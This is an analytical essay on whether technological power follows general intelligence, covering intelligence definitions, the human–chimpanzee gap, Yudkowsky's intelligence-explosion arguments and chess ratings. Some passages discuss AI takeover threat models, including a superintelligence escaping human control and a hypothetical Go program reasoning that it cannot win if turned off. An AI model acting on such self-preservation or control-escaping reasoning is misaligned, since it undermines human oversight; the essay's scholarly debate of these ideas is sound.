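# Does technological power track general intelligence?

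## What the claim says and how its terms are defined

Humans live on every continent, farm much of the arable land, and keep or kill most other large animals as it suits them. The usual explanation is that humans rule the Earth because they are the most intelligent species on it. In *Tool use and intelligence*, a written conversation with his fellow researcher Lukas Gloor, Tobias Baumann disputes a short version of this claim, that intelligence is the only advantage humans have over lions. He replies that the advantage lies in weapons, which took thousands of years of cultural evolution to develop, and that a single human without technology rules the Earth no more than a lion does.

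Much of what people expect of the long-term future depends on whether technological power tracks general intelligence. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine far more intelligent than any human could design still better machines and would leave human intelligence far behind. Later writers concluded that such a machine would also escape human control. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) calls this conclusion the singularity claim. It assumes that greater intelligence brings greater power. If power follows intelligence closely, whoever or whatever is most intelligent will sooner or later hold most of the power. If power comes mainly from tools, knowledge and cooperation built up over a long time, a more intelligent newcomer would still need access to them, and much would depend on who controls that access.

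Technological power tracks general intelligence if more general intelligence goes with more technological power among the individuals, groups, species or periods being compared. General intelligence means the ability to do well across many different cognitive tasks. This definition does not specify how to measure that ability, and people who argue about tracking often measure it in different ways without noticing.

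### Three meanings of intelligence

Psychologists have used batteries of short tasks to measure intelligence since Alfred Binet's test of 1905. Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental task tend to do well on the others too. As Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, recount, he called this pattern of positive correlation the g factor, with g for "general intelligence". An example with invented numbers shows how a psychologist extracts it. Suppose a thousand people take four tests, and their scores correlate like this:

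| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Pattern completion | Digit recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Arithmetic | | 1 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Pattern completion | | | 1 | 0.30 |
| Digit recall | | | | 1 |

Every correlation in the table is positive. If each score is a mixture of one common factor and something peculiar to the test, the correlation between any two tests equals the product of their loadings, where a test's loading is its correlation with the common factor. The squared loading for vocabulary is 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64, so its loading is 0.8. The same method gives 0.7 for arithmetic, 0.6 for pattern completion and 0.5 for digit recall, and these loadings reproduce all six correlations. The squared loadings average 0.435, so the common factor accounts for about 44 percent of the variation in scores. Because real data never fit this neatly, software finds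 the loadings that fit best. A person's estimated g is a weighted sum of their scores, with more weight on tests with higher loadings.

Two limits of g matter for tracking. First, g describes differences among the people who took the tests. An IQ score, as Legg and Hutter point out, always places someone relative to a larger group, so it has no natural extension to a crow or a machine. Second, a common factor need not have a single cause. The economist Robin Hanson, cited by Baumann, observes that most mental tasks use many mental modules at once, which would produce a g factor even if the modules varied independently. For example, if there are ten independent modules of equal importance and each test draws on six of them at random, two tests will share 3.6 modules on average and correlate at about 0.6, even though there is no single general ability behind the scores.

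Other psychologists treat intelligence as a set of separate abilities. Louis Thurstone proposed seven, including verbal comprehension, spatial visualisation and reasoning. J. P. Guilford proposed 120, and Howard Gardner's "multiple intelligences" include musical and interpersonal ones. A popular compromise puts g at the top of a hierarchy with more specialised abilities below it. If these abilities are considered separately, the claim that technological power tracks intelligence becomes several claims, since spatial reasoning might correlate with technological power while verbal fluency does not. Raymond Cattell also distinguished fluid intelligence, a flexible capacity to deal with new problems, from crystallised intelligence, the knowledge and skills a person has acquired. Crystallised intelligence includes what a culture has taught its members, so any correlation between it and their society's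 technological power would arise partly because both include that culture's knowledge.

The remaining meaning comes from attempts to cover humans, animals and machines at once. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, both computer scientists, looked for what psychologists' definitions have in common and arrived at this: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." The wording has lasted, and *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) still examines it as a candidate for a definition that would hold everywhere. Legg and Hutter turned it into a formula:

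$$\Upsilon(\pi) := \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

The agent, $\pi$ (pi), is a rule that gives a probability for each possible next action, based on everything the agent has seen, done and received as reward so far. An environment, $\mu$ (mu), responds to each action with an observation and a reward. The environment also defines the goal, because it determines what earns reward. $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect to collect in environment $\mu$, and Legg and Hutter include only environments in which the total cannot exceed 1. $E$ is the set of all such environments that a computer program could describe. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ halves an environment's weight with each extra bit. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight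 of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. The sum, $\Upsilon$ (upsilon), is the agent's universal intelligence. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) describes it informally as the agent's performance added up across all environments, with simpler ones counting more.

Legg and Hutter's formula ranks IBM's chess computer Deep Blue below a crude learning program that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations. Deep Blue's $V$ for chess is very high, but chess has a small weight because it is fairly complex, and Deep Blue can do nothing in the other environments. Nobody can compute any agent's exact score, because no program can compute $K$ in general. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) calls the measure "only a theoretical definition" that is unsuitable for evaluating real agents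 directly.

### Where the claim becomes true by definition

Goal-achieving capacity, in its everyday sense, is how well an agent reaches its goals with whatever body, tools, knowledge and allies it has. An agent that gains useful tools or techniques therefore gains goal-achieving capacity. If "intelligence" means this capacity, the claim that technological power tracks intelligence is true by definition. It then explains nothing, because no observation could contradict it.

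In his essay *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (16 May 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes making this mistake himself. Asked what intelligence is, he answered that it is the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person replied that the most intelligent person in the world must then be Donald Trump, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel concedes that he had in effect defined intelligence as power, and that by his definition Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. A narrower definition, something like skill with abstract concepts and rotating shapes, makes the claim testable again, but Patel thinks it then does badly, because the most powerful people do not top that scale. He thinks power comes mostly from the authority and trust that get large numbers of people to work together. He offers no data for the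 comparison, and how closely test scores track achievement has to be measured. His examples also concern political power. Stalin commanded factories and armies whose technology he had no part in inventing, so his case is more relevant to who directs a society's technological power than to where that power came from.

Baumann proposes reserving "intelligence" for innate cognitive ability and calling the ability to achieve goals "power", adding that the two of course correlate. This vocabulary is cleaner because either quantity can vary without the other, so a correlation between them is an empirical finding. "Innate" is perhaps stricter than necessary, since every test score also reflects schooling and nutrition. The ability only needs to be measured separately from the success it is supposed to explain.

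Legg and Hutter's formula partly escapes the objection, because $\Upsilon$ sums over all environments and Stalin's success in the Soviet Union belongs to only one. Legg and Hutter also distinguish intelligent choice from actual success, using a game as an example. A questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks "Yes or No?" about each in turn. A player who says yes gets the note. By the thirteenth note any sensible player says yes, and the questioner then shoots him. A dim player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and live. Saying yes was still the intelligent choice, because intelligence lies in taking the actions most likely to succeed given what one knows. The charge of circularity therefore applies to the loose definition people use in conversation. The problem returns when somebody tries to estimate universal intelligence from an agent's track record in the one world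 we have, because luck, inheritance and official position also affect that record.

### The charge of equivocation

Müller and Cannon argue that there is a similar slip in a well-known argument that superintelligent AI threatens human existence. The argument has two premises. The first, the singularity claim, is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Müller and Cannon accept both premises, but they read "intelligence" differently in each. In the singularity claim they take it to mean general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater. In the orthogonality thesis they take it to mean instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end without reflecting on the end.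 If the word changes its meaning between the premises, the conclusion does not follow.

Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep deciding what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. A chess or Go program is like the soldier, and is harmless as long as it considers only the board. To become dangerous, it would have to recognize that its electricity supply matters, or that it could bribe its opponent. But they argue that a system capable of that ought also to be able to consider whether winning is worth it. They imagine a vastly improved version of the Go program AlphaGo. People who warn of such systems assume it could think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" but not that some things are more important than winning at Go, a distinction Müller and Cannon find arbitrary.

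The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that all intelligence is instrumental, since he cannot think of an aspect of it that does not serve some goal. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips can consider changing that goal, but it will judge the change by how many paperclips would result, and so will nearly always keep the goal it has. As for the missing thoughts, Häggström distinguishes being able to consider a proposition from being able to conclude that it is true. Greater intelligence makes it harder to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because that proposition is false. The proposition that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal, is also false for a player for whom "negative utility" just means fewer wins. He grants that moral realism, the view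 that some things are good or bad regardless of anyone's goals, leaves part of the question open.

Häggström's narrow point seems to me to need only a modest premise, that an agent must judge its goals by some standard and will use the one it has. He writes that a high enough level of instrumental intelligence is just what the AI needs to reach its goal, because such intelligence is by definition good at achieving goals. That is correct, but only because of the definition, which is also why Stalin comes top of Patel's list. The claim that technological power tracks general intelligence requires that a mind that does well across many cognitive tasks also acquires the means to act on the world. This remains to be shown, and using one notion of intelligence throughout the argument does not show it.

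### Technological power and physical effects

Technological power is the capacity to deliberately change the physical world with tools, techniques and organisation. It is narrower than the capacity to achieve goals, which also includes winning an election or finding a spouse. This narrower scope makes it easier to measure independently of intelligence.

Energy use is the most obvious measure. A resting human body runs on roughly 100 watts, and humanity now uses more than twenty times as much per head, mostly from fuel. Any two societies or species can be compared by their energy use, but the figure includes waste. A hunter who sets fire to a large stretch of dry grassland releases more energy in an afternoon than a watchmaker uses in years. Another measure is the range of tools, counted as the number of distinct kinds a group makes or the number of parts in its most complicated tool. This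 suits archaeology, because tools survive and energy budgets do not, but the count depends on what qualifies as a separate kind of tool. A third measure is how much of its surroundings a group can keep the way it wants them, such as the temperature indoors, the supply of water, or the number of pests and infections. This comes closest to the definition but is the hardest to express as a number. The measures can rank groups differently, so anyone who claims that technological power tracks general intelligence should say which measure they are using.

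A physical effect is any change to the environment, intended or not, and the size of an organism's effects is a poor measure of its power. Microbes unintentionally added oxygen to the early atmosphere, which changed the planet more thoroughly than any engineering project has. Legg and Hutter joke in a discussion of animal intelligence tests that bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth if success were measured by survival or number of offspring.

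Humans have both intended and unintended effects on the world. Gloor counts the extinction of large animals on several continents as an accomplishment of early humans, while Baumann doubts that one can treat a species as an agent that accomplishes things. The hunters presumably meant to kill each animal, but probably few meant to wipe out the species. Likewise, engineers meant to build engines but did not mean to warm the climate. Such side effects are evidence of considerable power, but they are a misleading measure of it, because a clumsier technology that does the same job may have larger side effects.

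### Four comparisons and three forms

Technological power can track general intelligence in some comparisons and not in others. The comparison can be between individuals, usually from the same society and with access to the same tools, or between groups, such as firms, tribes or countries. It can also be between species, which differ in hands, voices and lifespans as well as brains, or between periods, in which people had much the same bodies but very different stocks of knowledge.

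A result from one of these comparisons does not carry over to the others. Patel mentions Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, while Britain, which had many people like him, built a global empire. One inventor proves little, but the example shows how results for individuals and countries can differ. If most of the benefit of an invention goes to people other than the inventor, ability may bring individuals only modest rewards and still make a large difference between countries. It is also possible that the cleverer members of every group make the better tools, while the differences between groups come from geography or trade. A reader's reply to Patel's essay describes an AI model that runs as thousands of nearly identical copies pursuing the same goals. This case is hard to classify as either an individual or a group, because the copies share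 the ability of one mind but do the work of many.

The relation between technological power ($P$) and general intelligence ($G$) can take different forms. Here $C$ is accumulated knowledge and tools, and $N$ is the number of people who cooperate.

In a steady correlation, power ($P$) rises with ability ($G$) over the whole range. A single exception would not refute this, but a long stretch over which $G$ rises and $P$ stays flat would count against it, as would many cases of equal $G$ with very different $P$.

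In the threshold view, ability matters mainly because it carries a species past the point where culture can accumulate. Below that point $P$ stays low whatever happens, and above it $P$ depends mainly on how long $C$ has been growing. Either of two findings would count against this view. The first is cumulative culture (techniques that improve until no individual could have invented them alone) in species well below the supposed threshold. The second is large differences in power that follow differences in ability among populations that are all past the threshold and have equal access to knowledge.

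The version with several inputs combines intelligence with the others, perhaps as a product such as $P = G \times C \times N$. Doubling $G$ then always doubles $P$, but the gain is a hundred times larger where $C$ is a hundred times larger, and almost zero where $C$ is close to zero. Gloor's guess that a superintelligence in the Stone Age would probably never achieve anything special fits this pattern. The view would be wrong about intelligence if differences in ability made no difference to the outcome when knowledge, tools and numbers were equal. It would be wrong about the other inputs if able individuals did just as well cut off from them. Anyone who holds the view should say beforehand which inputs count and roughly how much, because a theory with enough unmeasured inputs can fit any result.

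All of these share the difficulty that technological power can also raise intelligence. Technology makes better nutrition and schooling affordable, and these raise scores on intelligence tests, so a society's scores would correlate with its technology even if the abilities tested contributed nothing to that technology.

### Whether intelligence has a scale at all

The claim assumes that we can say which of two agents is more intelligent. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that any way of doing this on a single scale is arbitrary. They accept that general intelligence is the ability to use information to achieve many goals in many environments, but they argue that nothing determines how much each of the many possible goals and environments should count. One could list task types, weight each one, and arrive at an intelligence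 level of 3.56 on model X, while an equally plausible model Y would give a very different number.

On this view, humans look general mainly to themselves. They fail at nearly everything in the deep sea or in interstellar space, and they cannot detect electric fields in water. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call an intelligence familiar to the degree that it resembles human intelligence, and strange where it mixes great strengths and odd failures in patterns people do not expect. They think AI systems will be strange in this way. Scores on IQ-style puzzles may correlate with a wider set of abilities within one species, but that does not justify interpreting a machine's score in the same way.

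Legg and Hutter offer a partial answer, since their weighting, $2^{-K(\mu)}$, makes no mention of human interests. But it depends on the choice of reference computer. Switching to another computer changes the length of the shortest program by up to a fixed number of bits, which Legg and Hutter expect to be small for any reasonable machine. Even a ten-bit difference changes an environment's weight by a factor of 1,024, so the weighting may reduce the arbitrariness that Chilson and Schwitzgebel complain of, but it doesn't eliminate it.

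Barack and Jaegle's *Extended Intelligence* (2022) raises a different doubt, about whose intelligence is being measured. They define intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks successfully and argue that it belongs to an agent together with its context, much as a battery, a wire and a socket can light a bulb only when all three are combined. Their human examples are three men with Alzheimer's disease, whose abilities depend on their surroundings and the aids they carry. Otto wanders through Manhattan without aids and eventually finds the museum he wants, because the regular street grid limits how far he can go wrong. Notto carries a notebook and arrives more reliably. Wotto has lost his phone in the woods and cannot find his car at all.

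They raise an objection themselves: a plant needs carbon dioxide to produce oxygen, yet nobody counts carbon dioxide as part of the plant. They answer that only the parts of the context that are specific to a type of task count. Otto's notebook counts, but the air he breathes does not, because he needs air for everything he does. They admit that this test will not settle every case. They infer from the thesis that comparing intelligence across different agents in different contexts is ill-posed. One of their examples pairs Fred, a master toolmaker of the Middle Palaeolithic who after years of practice makes the best stone axes of his time, with George, a factory worker in the year 3000 who pushes a few buttons and turns out tool parts at astonishing speed.

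George's factory has far more technological power than Fred's workshop. If the factory also counts as part of George's intelligence, the same machinery is counted as both power and intelligence, so power tracks intelligence by definition, as it did with Patel, though for a different reason. That is a reason to keep Barack and Jaegle's cases but not their terminology when the question is what power depends on. One can instead treat intelligence as belonging to the agent and vary the context, by giving Otto the notebook or by training Fred on the buttons and George on the flint for equally long, and then compare what they can do. Researchers have run versions of this experiment with children, apes and people new to a technology.

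Intelligence can sometimes be compared without a single scale. In a footnote, Häggström treats intelligence as multidimensional and counts it as higher when it rises on at least one dimension and falls on none. This rule ranks some pairs but not others, such as a person and a dolphin, because the dolphin is better at echolocation and the person is better at reading maps. Another way is to fix the tasks first. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025), a paper on testing language models, defines a model's generality as its average performance over a stated distribution of tasks, without assuming that a hidden trait called intelligence produces it. The average depends on the distribution, but others can dispute the choice because it is stated. Anyone who calls a person more intelligent than a dolphin has to name the tasks, and then show that technology depends on them.

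## Arguments from the difference between humans and chimpanzees

Humans and chimpanzees descend from a common ancestor that lived several million years ago, and their brains still have much the same basic anatomy. Yet humans have landed on the Moon, while chimpanzees' tools are mostly sticks and stones. This looks like a natural experiment in which a moderate change to the brain was followed by an enormous increase in power. But it is a single case, and humans differ from chimpanzees in many ways besides their brains, so people have drawn opposite conclusions from it.

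### The argument in numbered premises

The fullest case that intelligence made the difference comes from Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, wanted to know whether a machine that used its intelligence to improve itself would gain enough each time to keep going. He treats human evolution as evidence on that question. He does not number his premises, but they come to something like this:

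1. Humans can do things, such as landing on the Moon, that chimpanzees cannot come near.
2. The human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, and most of the difference in ability comes from better algorithms, meaning better ways of processing information.
3. These improvements kept paying off throughout the evolution of hominids (here, the human line since its split from chimpanzees), with no sign of diminishing returns.
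4. A large part of the extra power comes from the greater ability of individual human brains, and not just from a one-time gain such as learning to accumulate knowledge.
5. Human brains are far from the best possible design, so there is a lot of room above them.
6. Therefore a mind well above the human level would gain a great deal of further power.

The claim that intelligence explains human power needs only the first four. The fifth extends this claim to minds that do not exist yet. Yudkowsky supports the fifth with psychology, remarking that most people cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. The philosopher David Thorstad objects to this extension in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), arguing that the idea of machines quickly improving themselves to many times human intelligence rests on "undersupported growth assumptions".

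### What hominid evolution says about returns

To support the second premise, Yudkowsky points out that natural selection can change the size of an organ quickly. If a brain four times as large had been enough to turn *Australopithecus*, an early hominid, into a human, evolution would probably have produced humans much sooner.

His argument for the third premise starts from the fact that the human brain uses roughly 20 percent of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same work with 19 percent. If extra thinking brought little advantage, selection would favour using less energy, and brains would shrink. Hominid brains grew instead, which suggests that better algorithms made additional brain tissue more valuable. Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox. More efficient lamps, for example, can raise total spending on lighting because people then want more light.

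The fossil record also gives some indication of how quickly intelligence improved. Yudkowsky puts 3.2 million years between *Australopithecus* and *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million between *Homo erectus* and modern humans. If each improvement had been much harder than the one before, he would have expected the later step to take far longer. He admits that the two steps may not be equal in size, and that his appeal to brain sizes, throat shapes and preserved tools is not fully rigorous.

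Population genetics gives him stronger support. A mutation that raises its bearer's expected number of offspring by a fraction $s$ has a chance of about $2s$ of spreading through the whole population. If it does spread, it takes about $2\ln(N)/s$ generations, where $N$ is the population size. In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3 percent advantage has a 6 percent chance of spreading and needs about 875 generations. With an advantage of 0.1 percent, the chance drops to 0.2 percent and the time rises to about 26,000 generations. If the returns on better brains had fallen that far, their evolution would have almost stopped.

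All of this concerns reproductive success, which is different from technological power. Brains might have grown because cleverer hominids outmanoeuvred rivals, attracted mates, or learned more from their elders. Yudkowsky concedes part of this, noting that if everyone prefers the mate who seems even slightly smarter, a small gain in ability brings a disproportionate number of offspring. And if brains grew because they helped hominids learn from their elders, that growth is evidence for the importance of culture as much as of intelligence.

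He also argues that diminishing returns would have let other species catch up. Millions of species are poisonous and none has taken over by having the best poison, but one species has taken over by thinking. However, culture changes so much faster than genes that the first species to accumulate knowledge would pull away from the rest even if returns did diminish.

*Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes another objection from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who argues that chimpanzee evolution was not mainly selecting for technology, science or the accumulation of culture, so it would be unsurprising if a few simple changes made a chimpanzee much better at all of these. Similarly, a strong runner who has never swum will improve quickly after a month in the pool, but this is little evidence of how much faster a trained swimmer could become. If Christiano is right, power increased so much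 partly because evolution began selecting for abilities it had neglected, and the human–chimpanzee gap is a poor guide to what a further increase in general intelligence would bring. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope likewise rejects using human history to predict that AI systems will suddenly start improving much faster than their training improves them.

### Smarter individuals or a one-time gain

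Yudkowsky concedes the most to his opponents on the fourth premise. He grants that nuclear weapons may owe less to the quality of a single brain than they seem to, because there are many more humans than chimpanzees and humans communicate far better. He says that credit given to one cause, whether large populations, writing or larger brains, cannot also be given to another. He compares this to a portfolio of stocks and bonds that returned 20 percent last year, where the better the stocks did, the worse the bonds must have done.

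He then argues both sides. Someone who credits individual intelligence can say that writing is useless without a mind able to use it. Chimpanzees with devices that passed skills directly from one brain to another would probably still not understand linear algebra after a million years. A sceptic can answer that nobody discovers and harnesses electricity alone. Speech and writing let people build on each other's thinking over centuries, and if no other inventions of this kind remain, the great gain from human intelligence was mostly a one-time gain.

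The defender replies that humans may have only just crossed this threshold. People cannot copy a complete skill from one head to another. Thousands of copies of Einstein sharing their thoughts, as copies of an AI system might, would accumulate knowledge much better than we do, so humanity could be 1 percent of the way across rather than 99 percent. The sceptic answers that the first 1 percent may have brought most of the benefit.

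A simple formula, which is not Yudkowsky's own, shows how this could be true:

$$L = 1 + c(N-1)$$

$N$ is the number of people, $c$ is the fraction of every other person's thinking that someone can build on, and $L$ is the total amount of thinking that ends up in one place. When $c$ is zero, $L$ is 1 for any $N$. When $c$ is 1 percent, a thousand people reach an $L$ of about 11, which is more than a hundred million people reach if they share nothing. But a hundred million people with $c$ at 1 percent reach about a million, while a thousand people who share everything reach only 1,000. For the larger population, raising $c$ from zero to 1 percent multiplies $L$ by about a million, and raising it from there to 100 percent multiplies $L$ by only about another hundred.

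Yudkowsky doubts that real cases are this clean. He asks why the printing press seems to have done more for civilisation than speech or writing did, if one early threshold brought most of the gain. This is a fair objection to the claim that the threshold has already been fully crossed. It is weaker support for the importance of individual intelligence, because printing raised $c$ among people whose brains had not changed. On this evidence, sharing knowledge kept producing new power long after the first step.

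Yudkowsky finds a second kind of threshold less convincing. Humans can grasp some concepts that chimpanzees apparently cannot represent at all, such as the number thirty-seven. In Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder*, any mind at the human level can think about anything thinkable, so there is nothing to gain from more generality. This idea resembles the computer science result that a sufficiently general computer can simulate any other, given enough time and memory. Yudkowsky replies that someone who cannot understand linear algebra could, if immortal and never bored, simulate the mathematician John von Neumann's brain by hand on an endless paper tape. That person still wouldn't understand linear algebra, and an immortal mouse could in principle do the same simulation.

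He concludes that every gain is one-time in a sense, since nobody can invent the steam engine twice, but he sees no reason to expect such gains to stop now. He is willing to believe that hominids crossed real thresholds, but he is extremely sceptical that all the big ones are in the past, because humans still cannot rewrite their own mental software or move onto larger hardware.

That is a reasonable answer about the future, but it doesn't answer the question about the past, because many gains could still be ahead even if individual intelligence contributed little to the gains so far. Yudkowsky himself says that growth records alone can hardly confirm or refute a one-time gain.

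Yudkowsky offers one piece of evidence on how much adding people helps. In 1999 the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, played a game over the internet against a World Team, with about five thousand people voting on a typical move. The team played far better than its strongest members could have played alone, but Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves. Yudkowsky infers that human brains combine very inefficiently. In the comments on *New report*, his post announcing the paper, one participant guessed that performance grows almost in proportion to team size up to five people, and that returns fall off badly as groups grow into the hundreds and beyond. Another noted that a new member of a team of five thousand will mostly look at moves someone else has already considered.

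The match tested people thinking in parallel about one position. Technology also accumulates over time, as each generation starts from what the last one worked out. Kasparov had this advantage too, because he had learned from a long record of other people's games. His win is evidence that adding people to a single problem soon stops helping, but it provides very little evidence about the value of accumulated knowledge.

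### Steps that can happen only once

In *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (2020), the writer Magnus Vinding uses the one-time gain to argue against expecting the gap between AI and humans to resemble the gap between humans and chimpanzees. He grants that humans beat chimpanzees on a wide range of cognitive tasks, though he says chimpanzees have better working memory. He thinks it matters more that humans learn language, learn readily from one another, and cooperate, traits that he says led to two "zero-to-one" differences.

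One difference between humans and chimpanzees is symbolic language, along with the science it makes possible. Humans went from having no theory of planetary motion to having one that predicts the planets' positions very accurately. Later theories can make those predictions more precise, but they can't repeat the step from no theory to an accurate one. Likewise, biologists can discover evolution by natural selection only once. The other difference is technology that improves from generation to generation. Humans went from harvesting no energy except through digestion to using hundreds of quintillions of joules a year, and any further growth adds to an existing total.

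According to Vinding, most of this change happened between early humans and people today, rather than between chimpanzees and early humans. Early humans presumably had about the same potential to learn mathematics as we do, but no culture that could teach it to them. If so, most of the increase in power came while individual brains stayed about the same.

He concludes that we would understand future minds better than chimpanzees understand us. He cites the technology writer Ramez Naam, who says he could use physics to calculate the computing power of a machine built around a star, and game theory to describe competition within it. But understanding a mind in general terms doesn't make someone able to compete with it, just as a person can know exactly how a chess program works and still lose every game to it.

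The argument also relies too heavily on the phrase "zero-to-one". Any increase from zero is infinite as a ratio, whether it ends at one stone axe or at a spacecraft, so the label does not measure how important the step was. It also does not rule out other steps from zero. For example, a mind able to copy its skills into another mind would be doing something no human has done. Vinding's historical point is stronger. If people with similar brains had stone tools in one period and power stations in another, something other than individual ability accounts for the difference. But people in both periods had a capacity to learn mathematics that chimpanzees apparently lack, and Vinding's account depends on that capacity.

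### What chess says about the human range

Some writers picture intelligence as a scale on which Einstein scores 100, an ordinary person 98 and a village idiot 90, while chimpanzees reach only 60 and future AI may score hundreds of points more than Einstein. On such a scale all humans are close together, and most of the range lies above them. Vinding tests this picture with chess, where the Elo rating system puts players on a common scale. The expected score of the weaker player, counting a draw as half a win, is

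$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{D/400}}$$

where $D$ is the difference between the two ratings.

In chess, at least, the range of human skill is wide, and the best humans seem fairly close to the best possible play. Vinding puts a beginner's Elo rating at about 300, an "Expert" at 2,000 to 2,199, and Magnus Carlsen's record at 2,882. He cites estimates that the best possible player would reach about 3,600. Carlsen would be 718 rating points below that player and could expect to score about 1.6 percent of the available points against them. The beginner is 2,582 rating points below Carlsen and could expect to score roughly one point in 2.9 million games against him. Computers also took more than four decades to go from beating novices in the 1950s to beating Kasparov in 1997, while computing power grew about a millionfold.

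The ceiling of 3,600 now looks doubtful. In recent years, computer rating lists such as CCRL's, which rank chess programs by their games against one another, have put the leading programs at about that level or higher. The comparison is rough, because these programs rarely play rated games against humans and ratings only measure strength relative to other players in the same pool. Vinding's main point can hold even if the ceiling is higher. At 4,000, the gap above Carlsen would be 1,118 points, still less than half the gap between Carlsen and the beginner. The ceiling would have to be around 5,460 for the two gaps to be equal.

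The width of the range is harder to interpret. A beginner is rated 300 because they have hardly studied the game, and a few years of practice can raise that rating by more than a thousand points without any comparable change in general intelligence. So most of the human range in chess reflects training and knowledge learned from others. The range shows that people of similar ability can perform very differently, which supports Vinding's emphasis on culture, but it doesn't show that innate human abilities vary widely.

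Chess also has fixed rules and a best possible result. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, calls the room for improvement above human level "headroom" and expects it to vary from task to task. Noughts and crosses has none, because a person can learn to play it perfectly. Weather forecasting may have little, because small uncertainties grow until more calculation no longer helps. She expects more headroom in tasks where speed of thought limits performance, or where humans use clumsy methods, such as mental arithmetic. Chess is therefore a counterexample to the claim that humans always occupy a narrow band far below the limit, but it doesn't show how much headroom there is in inventing materials or designing engines, which matters more for technological power.

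### Lions, tools and thresholds

The 2017 exchange between Baumann and Gloor began with the lion and the unarmed human. Gloor replied that Baumann had left something out, because a lion could not use the weapons even if it had them. Gloor argued that humans are above a threshold of intelligence needed to take advantage of culture, while lions and chimpanzees are below it. Past that threshold, tools increase what an able individual can achieve. Without tools, Einstein would do badly against a lion, while an indigenous hunter with the right experience might survive. Gloor thinks differences in intelligence matter much more in a society full of machines and libraries.

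Baumann described the same facts differently. He said that billions of people, living and dead, have made each of us more powerful by building tools and passing on knowledge, while the lion "just got unlucky" because nobody worked on its behalf. In his view, the apparent threshold might partly reflect the fact that people designed those tools for humans. Gloor asked whether there could then be a world full of tools made for lions, in which lions made our lives miserable. Baumann said that such a world was physically possible, if not for lions then for chimpanzees or elephants, but he did not claim it was plausible. Gloor later added that chimpanzees wouldn't achieve much even in a society devoted to educating them.

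That last claim is the most testable one either man makes, because people can give an ape tools and teaching and watch what happens. Both men agree that ability and tools work together, and they acknowledge that much of the rest of their disagreement may be about wording.

In *Response to a Conversation on "Intelligence"*, Vinding argued that humans took over the world with a set of tools that includes upright walking, vocal cords, nimble hands and a brain able to absorb culture. A brilliant head on a body without arms or legs, he wrote, would not escape a lion. He also rejected the contrast between intelligence and tools, because he could not see how cognitive abilities are not tools themselves. He did not accept a single threshold either, because people benefit from culture through many different abilities, as well as through good looks or an attractive voice. He compared intelligence to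 a country's GDP, a single number that predicts a lot but sums up many separate things.

Calling cognitive abilities tools is harmless, but it doesn't settle the dispute. Even if the brain is one tool among many, we can still ask how much more a society could do with better brains and the same other tools. Vinding calls differences in IQ "clearly consequential" in many contexts, and regards the brain as necessary for almost everything humans achieve, though never sufficient.

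The main disagreement is over Gloor's claim that ability pays off more as technology advances. He expects this in an environment that follows stable laws, offers varied things to explore, contains features that earlier agents have made useful, and still has plenty left to discover. He gives poker as an exception. The best players today have a smaller edge over average players than the best had five years earlier, because good teaching has spread and players have worked out much of the game. Vinding generalises from this sort of case, arguing that a newcomer to an advanced society faces more capable competitors and has more technology to master before it can overtake them. Both effects could occur at once if better tools increased what an able person could build and also what everyone else could build.

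### Dividing the credit between ability and tools

An illustration with invented numbers shows why arguments about credit tend to go in circles. Take the product form of the relation again, with only two inputs, ability ($A$) and tools ($T$):

$$P = A \times T$$

Ability and tools both start at 1, so power, their product, is also 1. Ability then doubles and tools grow to 1,000, so power rises to 2,000, an increase of 1,999. Doubling ability adds 1 unit of power if it happens when tools are at 1, and 1,000 units if it happens when tools are at 1,000.

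| Order of the changes | Added by ability | Added by tools | Ability's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability first, then tools | 1 | 1,998 | 0.05% |
| Tools first, then ability | 1,000 | 999 | 50.03% |

Both rows have the same beginning and end. Averaging them credits ability with about 25 percent of the growth. Dividing the growth on a logarithmic scale removes the effect of the order and gives about 9 percent, but the facts give no reason to choose that scale over another.

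If we add a threshold, so that tools stay at 1 unless ability has reached 2, then none of the increase happens without the improvement in ability, and almost none happens without the improvement in tools. Nearly all of the increase can therefore be attributed to either factor. Yudkowsky's comparison with an investment portfolio is misleading because returns on stocks and bonds add up, so attributing more of the total to one means attributing less to the other. When factors multiply, there is no single answer to how much of human power is *due to* intelligence.

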